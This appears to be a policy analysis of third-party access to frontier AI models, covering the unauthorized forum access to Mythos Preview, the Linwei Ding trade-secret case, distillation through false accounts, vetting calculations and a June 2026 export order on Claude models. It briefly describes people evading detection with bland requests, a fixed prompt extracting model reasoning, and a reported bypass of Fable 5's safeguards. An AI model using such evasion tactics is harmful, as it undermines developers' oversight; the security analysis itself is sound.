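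On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people had used the model regularly since the day it was announced. They belonged to a private online forum whose members look for information about unreleased models. According to the longer extract that Slashdot posted under the same title, Bloomberg's source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group combined this person's access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several AI developers.

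The source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. According to the source, the group had given Mythos Preview no cybersecurity tasks and had asked for things like simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Bloomberg received screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). These are good evidence that the group had access, but the claim that it did nothing harmful comes from one anonymous person with an obvious interest in saying so.

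In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, a spokesperson said Anthropic was looking into a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. The company had so far found no breach beyond that environment and no damage to its own systems. It did not confirm how many people were involved, how long they had used the model or what they had asked it to do.

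In *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, Jungco (2026) later cited a report that it was unclear which vendor was involved. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traced the Mercor breach to an open-source software tool that other hackers had already compromised. The thieves reportedly took about four terabytes of data, and the breach helped the unauthorized users reach Anthropic's model.

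Anthropic later enlarged the programme. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new member organisations on 2 June, and in October the company said it would move existing members into one tier of a broader verification scheme. It did not report the findings of its investigation in either announcement.

### Losing weights and losing hosted access

A developer that hosts a model can close a stolen account, check its logs to see what the intruder asked, and add new safeguards to the model everyone uses. Meta could do none of this with the leaked copies of LLaMA.

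But a developer can cut off an intruder only after someone notices. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report, which suggests that it learned about the group from journalists, two weeks after the access began. The group's dull requests probably helped it stay hidden, because a request for a simple website contains nothing for a safeguard classifier to block. The cost would not have attracted attention either. Anthropic priced the model's output at $125 per million tokens (fragments of words) once members had used up their free credits, so a website of 20,000 tokens would cost $2.50.

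On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On that forecast, which may be wrong, a thief who had copied the weights on 7 April would have been ahead of the market for about 8 to 14 months. That is about 17 to 30 times as long as the two weeks for which the forum group is known to have had access. The ratio is smaller if Anthropic took longer to shut the group out.

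Two weeks can still be enough to do lasting harm. A skilled attacker could have used Mythos Preview to collect unknown vulnerabilities, and would have kept the list after Anthropic closed the account. The Next Web notes that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning. Because of this risk, when a flaw had no fix yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. An intruder using an AI research agent could similarly keep a new training method, or answers to use for distillation, after losing access.

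Hosting a model also limits research. A team with LLaMA's weights could examine the model's internals and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a team that rents access can repeat it only if the developer keeps the model available and unchanged.

### What checks on the partners could have done

Even checks on every engineer at Glasswing partners such as Apple and JPMorganChase would probably not have stopped the forum group. The group got in through a supplier that tested models for Anthropic, and no one has reported that a partner was at fault.

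A know-your-customer check on the contractor might well have found nothing wrong, because it was a real evaluator with permission to use Anthropic's models. The problem was that this permission was too broad. The Next Web calls the incident a vendor's security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. That seems too easy on Anthropic, since a developer decides which models a vendor's account can access.

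Hurel and colleagues base their controls on established security principles. These include least privilege (giving each person only the access the task requires) and "assume breach" (designing a system as if an attacker were already inside). If Anthropic had required separate approval for each named person who used Mythos Preview, the contractor's general permission and the information from Mercor should not have been enough to gain access.

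Partner checks matter more for leaks that come from partners. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought such a leak almost inevitable. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. (He also asserted that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was that a random forum had managed it.)

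His argument about numbers is easy to make precise. Suppose that *n* people have access and that each has the same independent chance *p* of letting it escape. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 86%. Vetting that halves each person's chance lowers this only to 63%, while cutting the list to 200 people without improving vetting lowers it to 18%. These inputs are invented, and real people differ in risk and don't act independently, but a developer with a long list of users would need extremely good vetting to make a leak unlikely.

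In June Anthropic required each new Glasswing member to meet its security standards before getting access. This should reduce the risk from partners. It would help prevent another leak like the one in April only if vendors had to meet similar standards, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any for them.

### A small group with contractors and a shared key

In a hypothetical safety nonprofit, three employees and two part-time contractors use a hosted research agent. All five use the same access key, which someone has saved in the group's shared code, and nobody's job is security.

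The nonprofit's small size is an advantage. If 2,000 people at a large company each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access, the company has an 18% chance of a leak. The nonprofit would be as risky only if each of its five members had about a 4% chance, which is 400 times higher. Bad security habits could account for part of that difference. A developer that admits 400 groups of this size would also be giving access to 2,000 people, with 400 sets of security habits.

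The shared key is the most urgent problem. A contractor who leaves can keep using it until the group replaces it for everybody, a risk listed in the RUSI table as access persistence. If the developer sees suspicious requests, it knows only that they came from the nonprofit, and may have to suspend all five people to stop one. The developer should give each person a separate account that expires when their work is due to end. This would do more for security than a long questionnaire about the group's policies and take honest researchers very little time.

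The developer should also know who the contractors are. A check that covers only the three employees misses two of the five people with access, and contractors often work for several organisations at once. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* advises organisations in preview programmes to apply least privilege to third parties. For the nonprofit, this could mean that a contractor who prepares data has no access to the agent, while one who runs experiments can use it for only one project. The nonprofit can set these limits only if the developer's account system allows them.

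The nonprofit can't inspect all the software it relies on, and the Mercor breach began with a tool of a kind many AI teams use. Keys that expire after a few hours would help, because a thief couldn't use an expired one.

In practice, the developer will also have to watch for intruders. With research agents, flagging odd hours or heavy use would produce many false alarms. An alert when a new device uses an account is simpler, and it would also work against people who, like the forum group, avoid making suspicious requests.

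A group like this should not accept weights if hosted access is enough. It has no good way to protect them, and one copy on a stolen laptop could lead to a leak like Meta's. Researchers studying a model's internals could use a secure enclave instead.

A small group also has a strong reason to hide a mistake, because reporting it could end the group's access. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach there, according to Tom's Hardware, and a nonprofit that lost its only access halfway through an experiment might lose the whole project. A researcher who accidentally publishes a key may be tempted to delete it and say nothing, although the developer could cancel the key within minutes of a report. Developers could encourage reporting by promising to replace exposed keys quickly and to keep working with groups that report them at once.

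## Spies, insiders and false identities

The forum users who got access to Mythos Preview apparently just wanted to play with a new model. A rival company or an intelligence service would want more, and could recruit someone who already has access, open accounts in false names, or get its own worker hired. All three methods have been used, though mostly against companies rather than research groups.

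### A Google engineer and his start-up

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The job gave him access to confidential details of the chips and the software that runs them. According to the US Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he began copying those details in May 2022. He pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google monitored some transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023 he had taken more than 500 files. Prosecutors later raised that figure to more than 1,000, according to the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

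The charges concerned the design of Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer, not model weights.

Around June 2022, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent that winter in China, where he met investors to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and he did not tell Google about his involvement with either one.

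Google noticed an upload in December 2023. On 8 December, Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the 500 files he had uploaded earlier. Google found those about three weeks later, when its staff searched his network history after learning that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload, and Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

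Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reported that Google's cameras had also recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December. Ding was in China on the day he reassured the investigator, while his badge was still in the United States.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge's order, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes, concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he took the files. He did not apply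 to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyers had told the jury he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the government has appealed the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October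 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies.

So the courts have not established that Ding was a spy. This makes little difference to an outside group, because the prospect of a better job can be motive enough for theft. AI companies recruit safety researchers all the time, and someone about to join a rival could take transcripts, results and methods with them. The threat of prison may not deter them much, since sentences vary widely. In a case outside AI, the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced* reports a 46-month sentence for an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company that developed missile-detection technology.

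### Accounts in false names

Unlike Ding, who had real credentials, companies that want to distil a model can use thousands of false accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers in this way to train their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

In June Anthropic also told two US senators about accounts it linked to Alibaba, according to the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). In September it published a larger figure for Alibaba, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and one for Moonshot, reported in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. An exchange is one request and its answer. The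 last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Announced | Accused company | Period | False accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Not given | 24,000 | 16 million | 670 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 1,150 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | 3,500 | 151 million | 43,000 |
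| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 | 23 million | 4,300 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time and may include some of the same traffic, so they can't be added together.

Anthropic linked the accounts in February by comparing internet addresses, request metadata, payment methods and timing. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Some of the metadata pointed to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and some matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The accounts Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in September all used the same fixed prompt to extract the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

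Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. Anthropic found that many belonged to resellers, which replace each banned account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks slowing such operations is worth the effort but stopping them completely is very hard, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

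All the figures in the table come from a company that competes with the ones it accuses. Adevărul noted that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to questions from CNBC. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes similar accusations against six Chinese companies, but it is careless in places. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, even though it dates R1's release to early 2025. The technical evidence that Anthropic describes makes the general accusation credible, but the details deserve some caution.

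Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up false accounts had exploited these routes most often. Posing as a researcher was evidently an easy way to get access. Anthropic does not say how many false accounts used the research route, or whether any of them used a real group's name.

The accused companies may have wanted more than training data. According to Exame, Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude for AI research, including work on reinforcement learning and model design. Critics of wide access worry about this kind of capabilities work, which Alibaba allegedly did without having to infiltrate a safety group.

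### What one approved account could collect

On the busiest day, the 3,500 accounts linked to Alibaba sent nearly three million requests. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds.

At that rate, a spy using one account inside an approved safety group would need about six months to match the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, and more than 480 years to match the 151 million it attributed to Alibaba. Infiltrating a safety group is a very slow way to distil a model that is on general sale, but it may be the only way to get answers from one that the developer has reserved for a few groups.

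Restricted and recent models have so far rarely appeared in Anthropic's reports of misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one, a distillation case, involved a Claude Fable or Mythos-class model. But the methods that exposed the large campaigns would probably miss a spy with one account, because they depend on many accounts sharing a card, an address or a prompt. The spy's account would share these only with honest colleagues.

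The warning signs in the agencies' advisory could also flag legitimate users. They include new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. A small nonprofit that has just won a grant and started 50 agents would show both signs.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. If a developer did this to an honest group by mistake, the group could publish results based on the spoiled answers. A ban would do less damage, because the group would at least know about it. Developers should promise vetted groups that they will never do this. The promise would also give honest groups a good reason to accept vetting.

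### Remote workers for North Korea

For years, North Korea has placed computer specialists in remote jobs abroad under false names, mainly to earn money for the state. In July 2025, an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison for helping them. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen American identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, where she kept them running so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. Investigators seized more than 90 of the laptops.

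These workers sometimes take data as well as earning wages. In June 2025 the Justice Department described a separate scheme that had reached more than 100 American companies. As part of it, someone abroad had used a company laptop to access export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Neither account concerns a safety group, but the method would be well suited to infiltrating one, because small research groups often hire people they have only met on video calls. The stolen identities belonged to real Americans, so checking the documents alone would reveal nothing wrong. Comparing the worker's face with the document during a live call would be a stronger check, and handing over the research agent's hardware key in person would be better still. An honest employee would need to make only one trip, which would be very difficult for someone in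 Pyongyang.

None of the cases above centres on a spy inside an AI safety organisation or an evaluator. This is only mildly reassuring, because a group without Google's logs might never discover a theft, and one that did would have good reasons to keep it private. Hurel and colleagues list exploitation by state-sponsored actors among the security risks of outside access, but describe those risks as poorly mapped.

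### What each check can detect

An identity check can expose forged documents and, if it includes a live comparison of the person with the document, stolen ones. A check on a company must also establish who owns it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 台灣產經新聞網. This was legal, but a developer that checked only where such a customer was registered would correctly identify a Singapore company and miss its Chinese parent.

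An employment check covers past jobs, references, publications and other paid work. It can expose an invented career or a conflict of interest that has left traces.

For a security clearance, a government investigates a person's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and often interviews people who know them. The investigation may find debts or family ties that somebody could exploit. But clearances can take months, usually require a government sponsor and are mostly reserved for citizens. They also sometimes fail to stop spies. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent with access to top-secret files, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001.

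(Nationality, the criterion in the June 2026 order against two Claude models, is a poor substitute for any of these. It would have excluded Ding in 2019 along with every honest foreign colleague, but not the engineer in the missile-detection case, who was a citizen of both the United States and China.)

Continuous monitoring tracks what people do once they have access, such as where they log in, which files they move and what they ask an agent to do. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each check would work against the people described in this section.

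| Check | Worker with a stolen identity | Network of false accounts | Genuine researcher who changes sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Sometimes, with a live comparison | Often, if every account needs one | No |
| Employment | Often, if a former employer recognises the worker on video | Often | No, unless repeated |
| Clearance | Very likely | Does not apply | Sometimes |
| Monitoring | Often, through location and devices | Often, through shared patterns | Sometimes, if behaviour changes |

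The last column shows the hardest problem. Suppose a researcher joins a safety group with a real passport, a real doctorate and excellent references. Two years later, an intelligence service threatens her parents, who live in that service's country. If the developer repeats its identity and employment checks, she can pass by giving the same true answers as before, because these checks detect lies about a person's name and history.

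Ding had worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019. His first known contact with Rongshu came three years after he started, so the hiring checks were too early to find it. Another check on outside work in 2023 might have helped, since he was by then presenting Zhisuan to investors. Asking him would probably not have helped, because he was already hiding both companies.

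### Screening a thousand researchers

Suppose a developer gives 1,000 outside researchers access to an agent, and each has a 0.2% chance of being compromised, meaning that they secretly work for someone else or act under threat. Suppose also that screening catches half of the compromised people and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. All these inputs are invented. The formula from the Glasswing example gives the chance that at least one compromised person gets in. The first three results match that example, but the table also shows how many honest people each policy excludes.

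| Policy | Chance of at least one | Expected number compromised | Honest people excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit all 1,000 | 86% | 2 | 0 |
| Screen all 1,000 | 63% | 1 | About 50 |
| Admit 100 without screening | 18% | 0.2 | About 900 |
| Choose 100, then screen them | 10% | 0.1 | About 900 |

The developer would have to catch 90% of the compromised people to get from 86% to 18% by screening alone. Background checks are unlikely to catch that many when some of those people became compromised after they joined.

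The screening would reject about 51 people, one of them compromised. Because about 98% of those rejected would be innocent, developers should not treat a rejection as evidence of guilt or pass it on to other companies as a warning. They could offer an appeal that uses a second, independent check. If that check had the same error rates, it would reduce the number of honest people excluded from 50 to two or three, but it would also let the compromised person back in half the time.

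Limiting access to 100 people looks much better than screening if one compromised person is enough for a disaster, as when everyone receives a copy of the weights. But the limit excludes about 500 honest researchers for each compromised one it keeps out, while screening excludes about 50. If each person has a separate hosted account with a spending limit, the harm depends more on how many accounts are compromised. A developer could then reasonably use screening instead and admit most honest researchers.

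The calculation assumes that compromised people are spread at random, but real adversaries choose their targets. An intelligence service that wants access to an AI agent will look for the group with the weakest checks. If a developer halved the risk at well-run groups but left a badly run one alone, spies might apply for jobs there instead, and the overall risk might change little.

### The comparison with laboratory staff

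AI companies already trust thousands of employees, so the commenter on *Model access for third-parties* who expected a smaller number of outsiders to add little risk may be right. As a share of the risk from staff, the added risk is roughly

(outsiders / employees) × *k* × *h*,

where *k* is how many times likelier an outsider is than an employee to be compromised, and *h* is the harm a compromised outsider can do as a fraction of what a compromised employee can do.

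Take the commenter's ratio of one outsider to five employees. If outsiders are just like employees, so that *k* and *h* are both 1, the programme adds 20% to the existing risk. If outsiders are five times likelier to be compromised, it adds 100%. If those same outsiders can do only a tenth as much harm, it adds just 10%. (The values of *k* and *h* are invented.)

*k* could be well above 1 for a small group, because a five-person nonprofit has almost none of the defences Google had. Google had guards, cameras and restricted floors. Its network accepted only devices it recognised, staff logged in with two factors, and analysts looked for oddities such as a badge used in one place and a login from another. It also automatically limited network access for employees travelling in China. Ding still got past these defences for 19 months, so they give a large company less of an advantage than the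 list suggests. Perhaps the more important difference is that Google could afterwards reconstruct a year of uploads from its logs and lock his laptop remotely. If a nonprofit used a hosted agent, the developer would have logs of what the nonprofit asked but could not see where the answers went next.

There are good reasons to expect *h* to be low. Ding stole chip designs and data-centre software that no outside safety group would need to see. An outsider with a hosted agent can misuse it and collect its answers, but can't browse the company's files. This changes if the group also receives permission to fine-tune or versions without safeguards. The same commenter accepts that fine-tuning could still leak some of a developer's secrets.

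Some participants in the discussion objected to hiding special access from spies, because an evaluator that keeps its access secret can't publicly complain that it needs more. The secret also wouldn't last long if the group published research that obviously needed the model.

The biggest weakness in the comparison may be the number of employees. The commenter also thinks it plausible that companies will restrict their best models to fewer and fewer of their own staff. If only 200 employees can use such a model, 1,000 outsiders would outnumber them five to one, and the programme would add 500% to the risk even with *k* and *h* at 1. To keep to one outsider for every five employees, the developer could admit only 40 people across all the evaluators, nonprofits and universities that applied.

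## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer.

### The sequence

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

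On Friday 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

| Date | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
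| 12 June | Commerce issues the order | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations from the Mythos 5 rule | None | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | None | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | General public | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

The last column shows that government approval of access continued after the order ended. On 30 June, with the controls lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners would regain access to Mythos 5.

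### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

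The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person worldwide.

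The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order did not exempt Anthropic's own staff. It applied to an Indian researcher at the company on a work visa, but not to one with a green card. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to the visa holder in California counts as exporting it to India.

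It is doubtful that using a hosted model is an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the weights or source code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

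Commerce could reply that distillation lets a user extract many of a model's capabilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably includes a model's instructions for a cyberattack. But that would justify controlling only such answers, not the help a foreign researcher might want with statistics.

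Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS keeps to its reading of the law, it could treat any company that sells AI through the cloud the same way.

### Why a rule about some users stopped everyone

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address suggests where a customer is, but neither shows citizenship. Many requests from business customers come through software that a company has built on top of Claude, so Anthropic may know the company without knowing which employee typed the question. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the order could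 extend to contractors, and to agents or internal tools that pass a foreign employee's request to the model.

A small research group would have had the same trouble. Suppose an American nonprofit employs three US citizens, plus a Canadian and a German on work visas, and all five send jobs to one research agent through a shared queue. Even if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans, the nonprofit would have had to sort the jobs by the submitter's citizenship and ask a lawyer whether the Canadian could read the results of a job an American had submitted.

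The lack of a real-time check explains the complete shutdown on the first evening better than it explains why the shutdown continued for the next two weeks. During that time, Anthropic could in principle have asked American customers for passports and restored their access. Both sides wanted a quick settlement, according to Rozenshtein, so building a passport check for hundreds of millions of users may have seemed a waste of effort. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

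Even so, a developer that already vets 1,000 researchers by name could check their nationalities in a few days.

### Nationality as a vetting criterion

There is a reasonable security argument for the check. A government has more power over its own citizens than over other people, especially citizens whose families still live in the country. American investigators can examine an American's history more easily than a foreigner's, and a foreigner who steals something can go home. Keeping the weights in the United States isn't enough because, as Just Security points out, an adversary can benefit from a model's answers alone. RUSI cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that in late 2025 used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. A developer can also check someone's nationality against records but has to guess at their intentions.

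But the check can't stop Americans who take a foreign government's money, or foreigners who use an American's account or, like the North Korean workers, a stolen American identity. A foreign laboratory could also set up a Delaware company, which the regulations would treat as American, though its foreign employees would still need a licence.

To compare nationality with ordinary screening, suppose that 400 of a developer's 1,000 outside researchers are foreign nationals. Suppose also that 0.5% of them are compromised, against 0.1% of the Americans, so that foreigners are five times as risky. Screening is as accurate as in the earlier example of 1,000 researchers. (All these inputs are invented.)

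| Policy | Chance of at least one compromised person | Honest people excluded | Honest people excluded per compromised person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit all 1,000 | 93% | 0 | – |
| Screen all 1,000 | 73% | About 50 | 38 |
| Admit only the 600 Americans | 45% | 398 | 199 |

On these numbers, the nationality rule reduces the risk more than screening does, but it excludes eight times as many honest people. The rule would match screening on the last column only if about one foreign researcher in 40 were compromised, which seems far too high. The 45% is also optimistic, because an intelligence service that can't use its own citizens will try harder to recruit Americans or steal their accounts.

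A rule limited to a few countries would exclude fewer people, and it would keep much of the benefit if those countries account for most of the spying. It would still be unfair to honest researchers from those countries. The June order contained a provision written for such countries but applied it to Canadians.

AI safety research is international, and the order excluded people whose help the government needed. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Under the order, its British staff would have needed a licence to test them again. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could bar some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to fix the problem and, in the long run, make it hard for American companies to hire foreign talent. During those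 weeks, Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier for Fable 5, a model that its foreign employees could not legally use without a licence.

Excluded researchers can turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. RUSI expects restrictions like this one to push other countries toward such models, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

Commerce soon stopped relying on nationality. Its letter of 26 June exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 rule. An American at an unlisted nonprofit still could not use the model, even though a German engineer at a listed company now could. Employment is a better basis for vetting than nationality, since an employer knows much more about its staff than a passport shows, but access then depends on who gets onto the list. Reddie describes those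 on it as major US firms and government agencies, which does not fit a small safety nonprofit.

### The dispute over the order

The government's side comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. If so, officials wanted the model withdrawn and used the power that export law gave them over foreigners. They may never have thought that nationality was a good way to tell safe users from dangerous ones.

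Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that other public models could do the same things. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process. The company has an interest in playing down the flaw, but its claim about other models is the right one to test, because it concerns how much risk the Claude models add to what other models already pose, and outsiders with access to those other models could check it.

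Independent commentators disagreed about the danger more than about the procedure. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 too risky for public release, so the government had good reason to worry about Fable 5 too if users could easily remove its safeguards. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, accepted that the concern might be legitimate and rejected the idea that Washington had aimed the order at Europe. The think tank CEPA objected that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. An open letter quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that the order took the best models away from defenders.

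In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress create a review agency with remedies ranging from a patch for a narrow flaw to temporary restrictions for a severe one, so his proposal doesn't depend on how serious this flaw was. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and 30 days to publish written findings. That seems a sensible response after one company's private report led to a worldwide shutdown. The agency would need far more money than the government now spends. CAISI, which Rasser would build on, has about 30 staff and has received some $30 million since 2024.

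### Government approval of recipients

No public rule yet governs which outside groups may receive an unreleased model. The closest is an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce letter. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that developers may give government evaluators a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The executive order is voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement.

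The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June shutdown made the scheme voluntary in name only. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. OpenAI might have agreed even without Anthropic's example, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The same newsletter reports METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that at least one outside evaluator had the model before its general release.

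The White House finished a framework for these reviews by early August and kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers only closed models and, during the 30-day review, restricts employees' access to a model and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. These are sensible precautions, much like those in RUSI's paper on outside access. But Axios could not establish who counts as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments qualify.

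In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America and said nobody outside the administration knew the criteria. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could decide whether the UK's AI Security Institute can test American models before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, evidently hopes it can. After submitting the Astra model for American review, he said work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

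A safety group that wants early access can't prepare for criteria it hasn't seen, and it has no known way to appeal. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Act publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to evaluate models and to appoint independent experts to do so. Rasser's agency would accredit outside evaluators, which would at least give them a standard to meet. Accreditation would help METR more than it would help a group that wants an agent for its own research.

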